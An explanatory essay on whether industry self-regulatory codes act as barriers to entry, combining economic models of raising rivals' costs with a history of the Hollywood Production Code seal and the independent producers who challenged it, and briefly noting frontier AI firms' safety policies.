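# Industry self-regulatory codes as barriers to entry, from film, comics and broadcasting to frontier AI

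## The argument and the terms it needs

A self-regulatory code is a set of rules that the firms in an industry adopt for themselves, usually through a trade association. Critics have long argued that such codes protect those firms from competition. In 1950 the press accused Joseph Breen, who administered the Hollywood studios' Production Code, of shielding Hollywood from a competitor after he refused a seal of approval to Vittorio De Sica's *The Bicycle Thief* unless its distributors made two cuts. Time reported that without the cuts the film could not move from the art theaters into most American cinemas. Joseph Burstyn, one of the distributors, said in Motion Picture Daily (1950) that a foreign film without deals with the theater circuits lost 75 percent of its potential bookings. Frank Miller, in TCM's *Trivia and Fun Facts About The Bicycle Thief*, doubts the accusation, since the film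 was never likely to threaten Hollywood's escapist entertainments, and three independent chains soon booked it without a seal.

Critics argue that when a legislature threatens to regulate an industry, the leading firms respond with a code that burdens outsiders more than themselves. The public takes the code for restraint, and the pressure for legislation fades. Any of these steps can fail. According to the film history *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, Hollywood adopted its code to police itself and avoid outside censorship, but a code written under threat may still burden every firm equally, or not burden outsiders at all. Most of the dispute is over the burden on outsiders, and most of the terms below are needed to make that claim precise.

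The question now arises in artificial intelligence. The companies that train the most capable models publish their own safety policies, and three of them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, plan a joint standards body.

### Codes, incumbents and entrants

In *Self-Regulation*, Ogus (1997) limits the legal sense of the term to collective constraints that do not come directly from government and that produce results firms would not reach by each following the market. This excludes standards that a company sets for its own staff, though Ogus thinks they still matter to any discussion of regulation. Codes also vary in force, since a breach can bring legal sanctions, ostracism by the trade, or nothing.

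An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and an entrant is one that is new to the market or trying to get into it. Incumbents nearly always write the industry's code, because a firm that does not exist yet cannot help draft it.

### Two definitions of a barrier to entry

In everyday use, a barrier to entry is anything that makes it harder or costlier for an entrant to compete than for an incumbent. Economists have never agreed on an exact definition. Joe Bain, who coined the term in 1956, defined it as the extent to which established firms can keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. George Stigler, in 1968, defined it as a cost of producing that a firm must bear to enter but that established firms do not bear. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, blame this disagreement for a good deal of confusion in American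 courts, some of which have followed Bain and some Stigler.

A compliance cost that every firm pays shows the difference. Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, built a small model to analyze mergers, and it also fits a code. Suppose a code requires a testing program that costs each firm a one-off sum F, which it cannot recover if it leaves the market. Demand falls in a straight line as price rises (Q = 1 − P), production costs nothing, and each firm decides how much to sell given what the others sell. With one incumbent and N entrants, every firm earns 1/(N+2)² before paying for the program, so N entrants can enter profitably only if F is below 1/(N+2)². An incumbent on its own earns 1/4; with one rival, each earns 1/9.

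If those fractions are scaled up so that a lone incumbent earns $225 million and each of two competitors earns $100 million, a testing program that costs $110 million leaves the incumbent with $115 million. An entrant would pay the same $110 million and lose $10 million, so it stays out, and the price remains one and a half times what it would be with two sellers. This is a barrier under Bain's definition but seems not to be one under Stigler's, since both firms face the same cost. Schmalensee points out that entry in this model depends only on what the entrant has to spend, not on how its costs compare with the incumbent's. The $115 million the incumbent keeps with the program and no rival is also more than the $100 million it would earn with a rival and no program.

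The result depends on the kind of cost and on its size relative to the market. In Schmalensee's companion model, a compliance charge on each unit sold, equal for everyone, would create no barrier, because a barrier appears only if the entrant's unit cost is higher than the incumbent's. If the same testing program cost $50 million instead of $110 million, it would leave room for two entrants. The costs to look for in a code are therefore fixed costs, such as audits, laboratories or a legal department, that are large relative to the sales an entrant can hope for.

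A code that applies equally to every firm may still be a barrier to entry under Stigler's definition. If it merely writes down what the firms that wrote it already do, they spend nothing new to comply, and the entrant bears a cost that they do not. The United States' note to the OECD's *Roundtable on Barriers to Entry* (2005) describes a similar case in public regulation. Many states considered proposals to treat the supervision of real estate closings as the practice of law. Everybody would have needed the same license, but lawyers need one for their other work anyway, while the cheaper lay services that handle only closings do not, so the requirement would have shut those services out.

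Stigler's definition can also exclude rules that keep firms out of an industry. In *Barriers to Entry*, Carlton (2005) uses Stigler's own example of a government that caps an industry at 100 firms and sells 100 licenses on an open market. Every firm pays the going price for its license and earns a normal return, so there is no barrier by this definition, even though the cap keeps other firms out. Carlton prefers to ask how fast entry brings prices down. McAfee and Mialon address the same concern by distinguishing an "economic" barrier, a cost that entrants bear and incumbents never did, from an "antitrust" barrier, a cost that harms society by delaying entry. American courts have generally preferred wording closer to Bain's, according to the US note to the OECD.

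The choice of definition matters when a trade association defends its code, because the association can truthfully say that its members pay the same as everyone else even if prices stay high.

### Higher costs, exclusion and restricted output

Critics often treat three effects as one. The mildest is raising rivals' costs, where a firm gains from a rule because the rule costs its competitors more than it costs the firm. Rivals can still sell, but at a higher price, which lets the firms that wrote the code charge more too.

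Exclusion is harsher because it keeps a rival's product from buyers no matter how much the rival is willing to spend. It normally requires a gatekeeper, such as a theater chain, a distributor or a building inspector, whose refusal is enough to stop a sale. Pitofsky (1998), in *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, describes the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress designers who agreed to boycott any shop that stocked copies of their work. A copyist could not have got its dresses back into those shops by spending more on compliance.

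An output restriction is an agreement among competitors to sell or produce less, which raises prices. *The Three Types of Collusion* (Lande and Marvel 2000) distinguishes firms that restrict output, and so control one another, from firms that organize a boycott or raise rivals' costs, and so act against someone outside the agreement. The difference matters greatly to an entrant because, when incumbents hold back output, an outsider who can still reach buyers also sells at the higher price, which draws in more firms. A cartel therefore needs effective barriers to entry to last. For the same reason, proof that a code raised prices is not by itself proof that it hurt entrants.

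Some professional codes fit none of these descriptions. The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code, which reached the Supreme Court in 1978, barred members from discussing price until just before the contract was signed. By then a client had usually put so much work into specifying the project with one engineer that shopping around was hardly practical. The rule harmed clients whether or not it harmed any entrant, though it neither fixed members' fees nor attacked a rival. Lande and Marvel call this fixing the rules of competition.

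### How antitrust law sorts agreements

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade unreasonably, and courts apply it in two main ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements, including those to fix prices or restrict output, without examining their effects. Under the rule of reason, which governs most restraints, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. According to the US note to the OECD, a plaintiff ordinarily has to define a market and show that the defendant has a dominant share of it and that there are significant barriers to entry.

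Pitofsky, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission at the time, explained that courts generally judge industry codes under the rule of reason. One exception was a broadcasters' rule against advertising more than one product in a 30-second commercial, which a court held illegal per se because it raised the demand for airtime and its price. Firms that a code has kept out have more difficulty challenging it than the advertisers did. Pitofsky observed that lawsuits by competitors who did not pass an association's certification "almost invariably fail," especially where the firm can still sell without the certificate.

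### The case for codes

A rival explanation is that codes do what their drafters say, which is to protect the public or a reputation that all the firms share. According to Ogus, where buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, each firm is tempted to supply something cheaper and worse, which harms every firm in the trade. The firms therefore have a joint interest in setting a standard and punishing those that fall below it. Pitofsky adds benefits for buyers, such as safer products and compatible parts, and notes that a code can deter conduct that no law forbids, such as cheating in sports.

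A federal judge accepted a defense of this kind for the film seal in *Hughes Tool Co. v. Motion Picture Ass'n of America, Inc* (Bright, 1946). Howard Hughes's company alleged that more than 90 percent of theaters refused films without a seal. The judge found no proof of a single refusal and held that any restraint in pursuit of moral standards was reasonable. But the trade paper Harrison's Reports (1954) later wrote that in those years a film without a seal could not play the country's important theaters.

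The two explanations are hard to distinguish by reading a code, because both predict much the same text. A firm worried about the industry's reputation wants outsiders bound by the rules, since the public may not know one producer from another. A firm that wants fewer competitors also wants outsiders bound. The same committee, or even the same person, can have both motives.

The better evidence that self-regulators enrich their members comes from the licensed professions. Studies in Ogus's survey found strong evidence that eyeglass suppliers, dry cleaners, lawyers and dentists earned more than their training costs and greater responsibility would justify. Results for architects and other medical professions were less conclusive. But a license has the force of law and most trade codes do not, so these findings apply to a code only where something else gives it comparable force.

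### Five questions for each case

Five questions of fact are more useful than motives for comparing industries, because motives are hard to observe and a code may do harm that nobody intended.

1. What threat prompted the code? Firms facing legislation have reason to write a code on either explanation, but the threat also affects what happens afterwards. Research that Ogus cites on advertising and commodity exchanges found that self-regulators turned aggressive only when they thought public agencies might step in.

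2. Who wrote it? A committee of the largest firms can choose requirements that its members already meet. It is less likely to manage this if small producers, buyers or outside experts hold votes.

3. Whose costs did it raise most? The relevant figure is the cost of complying set against a firm's sales, together with how much of that cost the authors were already paying before the code existed.

4. What enforced it against outsiders? A code binds only those who sign it unless a gatekeeper, a court or a regulator applies it to everyone else. Without one, an outsider can ignore the rules and sell anyway.

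5. What happened to entry? A drop in the number of firms is weak evidence if demand collapsed in the same years, and late entry may be little comfort to buyers. The American merger guidelines in force in 2005, as the US note to the OECD described them, generally counted entry as timely only if it came within two years.

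## How a shared rule can cost rivals more than its authors

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and benefit from it. For example, American oil refiners had obtained import quotas that cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, although he estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners equally well. He argued that they favored quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. He concluded that any industry with enough political power to use the state would try to control entry.

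Rasmusen and Zupan (1991) made the same point in *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy*, using a numerical example in which a monopolist earning 8 faces ten potential entrants. A subsidy open to all of them, or extra government purchases, leaves the monopolist with nothing because entrants compete the gain away. A charge high enough to deter entrants lets it keep all 8.

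Stigler had limited evidence for his thesis. His best case was the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which were stricter where railroads ran short hauls and so competed most directly with trucks. A critique in ProMarket notes that he admitted to having only a "modicum" of evidence, and that much of the regulation of entry and prices in trucking and airlines disappeared within about a decade. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) credits him with opening regulation to political analysis but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

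Stigler also noticed that large firms get less from regulation because small firms have more influence over a legislature than over a market. The smallest refiners, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest. If the largest firms control the trade association, they can avoid that concession by using a private code. But they then lack the state's power to compel, and must find another way to make rivals bear the cost.

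### Why higher costs beat low prices

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared the strategy named in the title with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive a rival out and hopes to recover its losses later. A large predator loses money faster than its smaller victim, and the later profits are uncertain. A firm that raises its rival's costs can profit without driving the rival out. The rival cuts its output, and the firm can immediately raise its price or take more of the market. They gave the example of a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it.

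The rule need not single anyone out. In the *Pennington* case, large coal producers allegedly encouraged the miners' union to win a higher wage across the industry. Every producer would pay the same wage, but according to Oliver Williamson's analysis, which Salop and Scheffman cited, it raised costs more for small producers, which relied more on labor, than for large ones, which relied more on machinery.

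Under Salop and Scheffman's test, the strategy pays if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost, measured at the output the firm was already producing.

### A worked example

Two firms, an incumbent and a rival, sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs either firm 40 to make. Each firm chooses its output taking the other's as given. Its most profitable output is half of what remains after subtracting its unit cost and the other firm's output from 100. Each therefore sells 20 units at a price of 60, for a profit of 20 × 20 = 400.

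Now a code adds 5 to the incumbent's unit cost and 20 to the rival's. If the incumbent kept selling 20, the rival would cut its output from 20 to 10 and the price would rise to 70. The incumbent would collect 10 more per unit and spend only 5 more, so its profit would rise to 500. It earns even more by increasing its own output as the rival cuts back. Once both have adjusted, the incumbent sells 23.33 and the rival 8.33, at a price of 68.33. The incumbent earns about 544 and the rival about 69.

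To find the general condition, let the code add *a* to the incumbent's unit cost and *b* to the rival's. Solving the two firms' output rules together gives

incumbent's output = 20 + (b − 2a)/3,

and in this market a firm's profit is the square of its output. As long as the rival still sells something, the incumbent gains only if *b* is more than twice *a*. The factor of two comes from the rival's response. It cuts output by half of its own cost increase, so the price goes up by *b*/2, and that has to exceed *a*. This is Salop and Scheffman's test, moved from their setting of one dominant firm and many small ones to a market with two sellers.

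A code that adds 5 to both firms' unit costs fails the test. Each firm then sells 18.33 units and earns about 336, so the incumbent would have no reason to propose the code.

A fixed cost can drive the rival out of the market. Suppose that, besides adding 5 to the incumbent's unit cost and 20 to the rival's, the code requires each firm to spend 100 on audits, however much it sells. The rival's profit of 69 before the audit does not cover that, so it would lose about 31 by staying, and it leaves. The incumbent, now alone, sells 27.5 at a price of 72.50 and earns about 656 after paying for its own audit. The audit alone would not have removed the rival, because without the extra unit costs each firm would still have earned 300 after paying for it. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory dealt mainly with costs that vary with output.

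The last column of the table shows the buyers' surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they did pay. It leaves out any safety the code provides.

| Code | Price | Incumbent's profit | Rival's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.00 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Adds 5 to each firm's unit cost | 63.33 | 336 | 336 | 672 |
| Adds 5 to the incumbent's, 20 to the rival's | 68.33 | 544 | 69 | 501 |
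| The same, plus a fixed 100 each; rival leaves | 72.50 | 656 | 0 | 378 |

The example favors the strategy by assuming that buyers have nowhere else to go. If they could switch to a close substitute not covered by the code, the price would rise less and the incumbent might gain nothing. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, the working version of an article published in 1987, also showed that where further entry is blocked, the higher price can leave rivals better off even though their costs have risen. Smaller firms may therefore accept a code that harms buyers, so their failure to object is weak evidence in the code's favor.

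### Why a voluntary code needs a gatekeeper

This all assumes that the rival follows the code. If it doesn't, its unit cost stays at 40 while the incumbent's rises to 45. The incumbent's profit falls to about 278 and the rival's rises to about 469, so a code that binds only its authors helps their competitors.

Trade associations have little power to prevent this. Lopatka (1991), in *Antitrust and Professional Rules*, observed that national manufacturers' associations usually cannot make even their own members comply, because a firm that would profit from breaking the code can resign.

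A code can exclude rivals if a gatekeeper agrees to apply it. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, explained how by treating a retailer as a supplier. A gas station supplies a refiner with a site, pumps and attendants, and in the same way a theater supplies a film producer with a screen. A firm that persuades such suppliers to refuse its rivals acquires what they call an exclusionary right. Krattenmaker and Salop wrote about agreements between buyers and suppliers and set aside agreements among competitors alone, so their analysis covers a code only once a gatekeeper has agreed to apply it.

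Their method tests first whether the arrangement unavoidably and significantly raises rivals' costs, and then whether that gives the firm power to raise its own price. Many refusals don't raise rivals' costs enough to meet the first test. If one chain of shops drops a rival's product, the rival can often move to the shops that its competitor has stopped using, and nobody's costs change much. Courts in older cases overlooked this and condemned such contracts simply for closing off part of the market.

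The refusal does real damage when the gatekeeper is hard to replace. Krattenmaker and Salop's example is *Terminal Railroad*. A group of railroads acquired the only railroad bridges across the Mississippi at St. Louis, so a competitor that did not want to depend on the group's terms had to build its own bridge or run ferries. The refusal can also do damage when nearly all the gatekeepers sign up, because the few that remain can then charge the excluded firms more.

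An incumbent gains more from a code that excludes its rival than from one that only raises costs. If a gatekeeper refuses to take the rival's product on any terms, the incumbent in the example sells alone and earns about 756 before any fixed cost, 356 more than it earned without a code. It could share some of that gain with the gatekeeper to compensate it for giving up a product it might have sold. A gatekeeper might also enforce the code without payment if it fears lawsuits or public anger.

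### Why restricting output invites entry

The same two firms could instead agree to sell less. If each sells 15 rather than 20, the price rises to 70 and each earns 450. But suppose a third firm has the same unit cost of 40, must spend 150 to set up, and expects the other two to keep their output where it is. If they sell 40 units in total, it could earn only 100 before the set-up cost, so it stays out. If they sell 30, it could earn 225, so it enters. The price then drops to 55, and the first two firms earn 225 each, down from 400 before they agreed.

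A code can restrict output less openly. Langenfeld and Morris (1990), in *Rent Increasing Costs*, showed that identical firms can gain from a rule that raises their own costs, provided it makes additional units more expensive to produce and so discourages each firm from expanding. In their example, 76 firms each sell 50 units at a price of 62 and just break even. After they adopt such a rule, the price rises to 75 and they all make a profit for a time.

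The code's long-run effect depends on whether newcomers have to obey it. If they do, firms keep entering until the profits are gone, and the market ends up with 104 firms selling 24 units each, still at a price of 75. If they don't, they undercut the group and the price falls back to 62. In the first case, the number of firms is a poor measure of the code's harm, because buyers are permanently worse off even though the number of sellers rises by more than a third.

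### What the threat of legislation adds

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) suggests why codes tend to appear when lawmakers start to take an interest. It treats political action as a kind of entry. Consumers can enter politics and get a law passed, but organizing is expensive. Firms can deter them by voluntarily restraining themselves enough that a campaign for a law is no longer worth the expense.

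Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign to win it would cost 30. If the firms do nothing, the public campaigns and comes out 70 ahead. If the firms voluntarily adopt measures worth 75, a law would add only 25, so the public has no reason to spend 30 campaigning for it. The public gets 75 instead of 70 and the firms avoid the stricter law, so both can be better off than if Congress had acted. If the campaign cost more than 100, the firms would face no threat of a law and could do nothing.

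The threat of a law can produce a generous code or a costly one, depending on whether the people making the threat notice what happens to prices. Suppose the firms offer the code from the worked example, which raises their own unit costs by 5 and their rivals' by 20. It might provide safety worth 75 but cost buyers about 299 in higher prices. Campaigners who care only about safety would still be satisfied.

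### Codes that protect buyers or a shared reputation

Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) gives the best economic argument that a minimum standard can help buyers who cannot judge quality. Suppose half the sellers offer a product that is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to make, and half offer one that is worth 40 and costs 30. Buyers who cannot tell the products apart will pay at most the average value, 70. The better sellers cannot cover their costs, so they withdraw. Only the worse product remains, and each sale creates 10 of value. A standard that shuts out the half of sellers offering the worse product brings the better one back, and each sale then creates 20.

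This does not justify every standard. If the worse product cost only 10 to make, each sale would create 30 in value, and banning it would be a loss. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable in such markets, so buyers' ignorance alone does not justify one. Jonathan Berk went further and argued that prices already fall to reflect the risk of meeting a charlatan, while forcing charlatans out reduces competition and raises prices (summarized in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2018). Leland himself concluded that a standard is likely to be too high if the industry sets it.

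Reputation gives firms a different reason to police one another. Barnett and King (2008) argued in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that firms in an industry share a reputation much as fishermen share a fishery, because outsiders often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one. They cite research which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled vehicles, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, a Dow Chemical vice president said his company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from another firm's accident. The American chemical industry responded to the disaster with a code called Responsible Care.

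Barnett and King distinguish two ways a code might protect reputation. It might reassure the public about the whole industry, through safer plants, better information or joint lobbying, which also helps firms that never joined. Or it might mark members as safe and direct suspicion toward everyone else. The second works only if membership is too costly for poor performers and someone credible, usually an outside auditor, checks compliance. Even when the code accurately marks its members as safe, it can leave a careful small firm that cannot afford the audit looking unsafe.

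### What would tell the explanations apart

A price rise does little to show which of these explanations is right, since better products cost more under all of them. Sales are more informative. In the worked example, total output falls from 40 to about 32 because buyers get the same product at a higher price. If a code has restored trust, buyers should be willing to buy more at any given price, so sales should be higher than the price rise alone would suggest.

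If the only problem is that buyers cannot recognize quality, certification gives them the information they need and leaves the cheaper product on sale. According to a summary by Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would probably be better than a compulsory minimum standard. Authors who insist that gatekeepers refuse uncertified products therefore need another reason, such as danger to third parties or damage to the whole industry's reputation.

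Compliance spending by the firms that wrote the code also helps show whether the code was meant to protect the industry's reputation or to keep rivals out. Under the reputation theory, members have to change what they do, so their costs should rise and their accidents should fall. An incumbent seeking a barrier would want its own compliance cost, *a*, to be close to zero.

It is hard to infer why firms wrote a code from whether they support legislation. Innes and Sam (2008) list two opposite motives for cutting pollution voluntarily: to deter lobbying for stricter standards, and to encourage stricter standards that burden rivals. A firm with the first motive should oppose a law that copies its code, while a firm with the second should welcome it. But Lopatka points out that a profession would also welcome such a law if it were trying to stop low-quality outsiders from trading on its good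 name.

Motives can also change within one organization. The New York Clearing House Association, a private body of Manhattan commercial banks that operated from 1853 to 1913, began as a way for banks to gain from coordination. In *The Failure of Private Regulation*, Yue, Luo and Ingram (2013) found that control by powerful members limited the association's ability to keep order in the market. Tracking a code for years after its adoption, especially after lawmakers lose interest, can therefore help reveal firms' motives. Firms that accepted restraint only to avoid a law can then be expected to relax it, while firms that gain from their rivals' costs can be expected to keep the code for as long as the gatekeepers enforce it.

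## Film: the Production Code seal and independent producers

American censors were cutting films long before the studios had a code. The Supreme Court upheld state film censorship in 1915, and after 1921 seven states and many cities had boards that could cut or ban a film. According to Richard Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, places with such boards accounted for more than 60 percent of the industry's American sales.

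The studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, adopted its Production Code in 1930, but pressure for federal regulation kept growing. By the end of 1932 nearly forty religious and educational organizations had called for it, according to the history of the association that Flinders University Library publishes with its archive. In 1934 Catholic bishops recruited the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from indecent films, and a boycott began in Philadelphia, where Warner Bros. owned many theaters. Maltby repeats reports that receipts there fell by 40 percent. The historian Clayton Koppes, in *Show Stoppers* (2012), gives a loss of 15 to 20 percent at neighborhood theaters, most of which belonged to independents. On June 13, 1934 the association's board created the Production Code Administration under Joseph Breen and gave it the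 power to withhold a seal from any film.

### How the seal reached outsiders

Breen's office reviewed finished films from both members and nonmembers, and every print of an approved film carried the seal. The association's members agreed not to distribute a film without it. A producer whom Breen turned down could appeal only to the association's board, so an independent had to appeal to its largest competitors. Koppes notes that these appeals were rare and seldom succeeded.

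The studios had less control over the code's content. Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, drafted its moral principles at the suggestion of Martin Quigley, a Catholic trade publisher. A committee of producers condensed them into a list of prohibitions, which built on the cuts that state and foreign censors already demanded. The studios therefore seem unlikely to have chosen rules that only rivals would find expensive. If the seal kept rivals out, it was because of how the studios enforced it.

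The best-known penalty was a fine of $25,000, which was small compared with the cost of a major film. According to The Film Foundation's *Out of the Vaults*, United Artists invested $1 million in *The Man with the Golden Arm*, which it released without a seal in 1955. Maltby calls the fine window dressing. The association never tried to collect it, and doing so would probably have broken the antitrust laws.

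The theaters mattered far more. Five companies (Paramount, Twentieth Century-Fox, Warner Bros., RKO and Loew's, the parent of MGM) made films, distributed them and owned theaters. Koppes estimates that their chains had about 20 percent of the country's theaters but took in 50 to 80 percent of the revenue. The chains included the big downtown theaters that showed new films first and charged the highest prices.

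Suppose a film costs $1 million and would return $1.5 million to its producer if every theater could show it. If the studios' chains refuse it and its income falls in line with Koppes's range, it returns between $300,000 and $750,000, and the producer loses at least $250,000. A $250,000 film with the same audience would still make money. The seal was therefore a much greater threat to expensive independent films, which competed directly with the studios' own, than to cheap ones.

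### The federal study of 1941

The Temporary National Economic Committee, which Congress had set up to study monopoly, reached the same conclusion in 1941 in its monograph on the film industry, number 43 in the series *Investigation of concentration of economic power*. The United States had about 110 film producers, but eight companies made about 70 percent of the features: the five that owned theaters, plus Universal, Columbia and United Artists.

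Monograph 43 argued that refusing a seal to a first-class independent film would make it an immediate financial failure, because none of the 2,800 theaters the large companies controlled could show it. Breen's office might also make a film fail by granting the seal only on condition that the producer remove a few short passages on which the film's appeal depended.

An independent also had to pay for a film before it knew whether the film would get a seal, because Breen's office commented on scripts but decided on the seal only when the film was complete. Unlike most of the eight large companies, which released 40 to 60 films a year, an independent with a single film could not absorb its loss.

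The argument about the 2,800 theaters is a prediction based on who owned them, and it overstates how strictly the theaters followed the rule. Maltby reports that studio-owned theaters showed two documentaries without a seal in the late 1930s. One of them, *Birth of a Baby*, clearly broke the code. But neither film was the kind of commercial feature the committee had in mind.

The same study conceded that independent producers had made few complaints about Breen's office. This counts in the code's favor, and may mean that most producers got their seal without much trouble. In the foreword to *A Code to Govern the Making of Motion and Talking Pictures* (1934), the association stated that nearly all American films, and most foreign films shown in the country, followed the code. But an independent that needed the studios' theaters for its next film had good reason to keep quiet, and a producer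 who dropped an idea because Breen was sure to reject it had no refusal to complain about.

The committee doubted that an interested group of companies should have such control over the business of potential competitors, even if Breen's office had always acted fairly. It pointed out that the industry had long opposed government censorship, arguing that officials might use the power unwisely, and asked why anyone should trust a private group more.

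In 1933 the film industry, like many others, received a federal code of fair competition. Large companies dominated the authority that ran it, although its ten seats were split evenly between companies with studio ties and companies without them. According to Monograph 43, a government review board found that only two of the ten members were really independent. Independent theater owners still won some concessions under the code, which Monograph 43 attributed to the government's involvement.

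In July 1938 the Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against the major film companies, alleging that they used the Production Code to censor the whole industry and that this held back companies that might have challenged them with new kinds of film. The association responded by narrowing Breen's powers. From 1939, according to Flinders University Library, his office had to keep its rulings under the code separate from its advice on other matters, such as whether a political subject might offend a foreign government.

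### *The Outlaw* in court

The best-known legal challenge came from Howard Hughes over *The Outlaw*, a Western about Billy the Kid. Hughes obtained a seal after cutting about half a minute, according to David Hayes's *The First "Un-Censored" Movie* (1998), which corrects the popular story that he defied the code by showing the film without one. Breen's office had at first refused the seal, but the association's board granted it on appeal in May 1941.

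To keep the seal, Hughes had to submit all advertising for the film and use only what the association approved. The association could cancel the seal if he broke the rules. Its advertising office approved 26 newspaper advertisements and 187 of the 202 photographs he submitted. It rejected drawings that emphasized the breasts of the star, Jane Russell, and advertisements that falsely promised the film "exactly as it was filmed." Hughes used rejected material, along with some he had never submitted. In 1946 his company sued to stop the association from canceling the seal.

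The company sued partly under the Sherman Act, alleging that the association's members had conspired to monopolize film production and distribution, and that their control of theaters forced practically every producer to submit scripts and films to Breen. It called the refusal of films without a seal a group boycott and asked for $5 million in damages. It also argued that the system discouraged producers from making films about controversial subjects.

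On June 14, 1946, federal judge John Bright refused a preliminary injunction, mainly for reasons that had little to do with competition. He reasoned that Hughes had accepted the seal on certain conditions and could not keep the benefit while rejecting them. If the association was an illegal combination, the court should not help Hughes enforce an agreement with it. Hughes would then share the blame for that agreement unless he had signed under economic pressure, and Bright saw no evidence of that.

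The judge considered the Sherman Act. Some of the association's members had agreed not to distribute unapproved films, and he excused this agreement because of its moral purpose. He added that no violation had yet harmed Hughes. For that to happen, the association would first have to cancel the seal, and then either theaters would have to refuse the film or its distributor, United Artists, would have to drop it. United Artists did not belong to the association at the time, and neither did at least three other distributors. Many unsealed films were showing around the country. Hughes himself said that *The Outlaw* had broken box-office records in three southern cities where the theaters refused to use the disputed advertising. The judge called the matter "a tempest in a teapot" and suspected a publicity stunt.

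The ruling is weak evidence that theaters would show films without a seal. The judge found no theater that had refused *The Outlaw*, but the film still had its seal, so theaters did not yet have that reason to refuse it. He observed that unsealed films were showing, but did not distinguish the large first-run theaters from the rest. He also relied on written statements, before any trial, a point Hughes stressed when he said he would fight on (*Hughes Denied Injunction in 'Outlaw' Case*, Showmen's Trade Review, 1946).

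Later events support both sides. The association was expected to revoke the seal in July 1946, but it held off after Hughes crashed his plane in Beverly Hills, according to Variety's *Johnston Office Laying-off 'Outlaw' Situation Because of Hughes' Crisis* (1946). Meanwhile the film did very well, and Hughes's head of sales told The Film Daily (1946) that he expected it to gross $12 million to $13 million in the United States in its first year. In 1947 the theaters that followed the code shut the film out, according to the National Coalition Against Censorship (NCAC), an exclusion the judge had thought too speculative to consider. The film continued to succeed in art houses and independent theaters, though few independent producers could have matched the $2 million Hughes claimed to have invested or the publicity he generated.

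### After the studios lost their theaters

The government's 1938 antitrust suit led to a limited settlement in 1940, and the Justice Department revived the case after the war. On May 3, 1948, the Supreme Court ruled against the studios in *United States v. Paramount Pictures*. G. Vaughn Joy explains in ProMarket that the Court focused on theaters because they earned more than production or distribution. The five largest companies eventually had to give up their theaters. RKO agreed in November 1948 and Paramount three months later, while MGM held out until 1955.

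The Court did not strike down the Production Code, so the decision offers a rough test of how the seal had worked. Breen could still refuse a seal, and the association could still threaten its members with a fine, but those members owned fewer and fewer theaters. If the seal's force had come from theater ownership, unsealed films should have begun to reach large audiences.

In May 1950, during negotiations over *A Streetcar Named Desire*, its director, Elia Kazan, threatened to quit if Breen insisted on removing a rape from the story. According to *Crise du dispositif (1948-1968)*, a French history of Hollywood's self-regulation, Breen's office feared that the producers might release the film without a seal. Breen accepted an implied rape in exchange for a new ending. The film still needed 68 changes to win its seal.

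Otto Preminger then deliberately tested the system with *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about a young woman who talks frankly about sex but intends to remain a virgin until she marries. Breen refused it a seal in April 1953 because it treated seduction and chastity lightly. The association's board upheld him in May. United Artists, which had since rejoined the association, left it to avoid the fine and released the film that summer.

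The Fox West Coast chain canceled its bookings, but Stanley Warner, United Paramount and National Theatres accepted the unsealed film. These three companies were the former theater businesses of Warner Bros., Paramount and Fox, and *Crise du dispositif* credits them with 2,400 theaters. In 1941, the federal study had expected these chains to refuse a film without a seal.

By the end of 1953 the film had played in more than 3,300 theaters in the United States and Canada and taken over $8.5 million at the box office in 21 weeks, according to United Artists' advertisement in Motion Picture Daily (1953). United Artists also claimed that the film had earned 81 percent more than *High Noon* in 68 cities, though the distributor chose the comparison. TCM's *The Moon Is Blue* gives a domestic figure of $4 million and ranks the film 15th for the year. The lower figure is probably the distributor's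 share, since theaters keep part of the ticket price.

RKO, one of the five companies that had enforced the code, also released *The French Line* without a seal. Independent Exhibitors Film Bulletin (1954) reported that the film set a house record at the Fox Theatre in St. Louis. In 1955 Preminger and United Artists again released a film without a seal, *The Man with the Golden Arm*, in which Frank Sinatra plays a heroin addict. The code banned the subject of drug addiction. United Artists left the association a second time, and many theaters booked the film. TCM's *The Man with the Golden Arm* describes the film as a commercial success but gives no figures. The association later revised the code and granted the film a seal in 1961.

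New York's state censors had approved *The Man with the Golden Arm* without cuts, according to Motion Picture Daily's *N.Y. Censor Board Approves 'Arm'* (1955). The private code was therefore stricter than the official censors in one of the country's most important markets, although the studios had always argued that the code spared producers trouble with such censors.

These films were unusual, however. Preminger had directed for Fox, and *The Moon Is Blue* had been a success on Broadway and had a major star, William Holden. The refusals also brought free publicity. Time's *The New Pictures, Dec. 26, 1955* (1955) remarked that a refusal usually boosted a film's box office. A serious drama by an unknown producer would probably have gained much less from the controversy.

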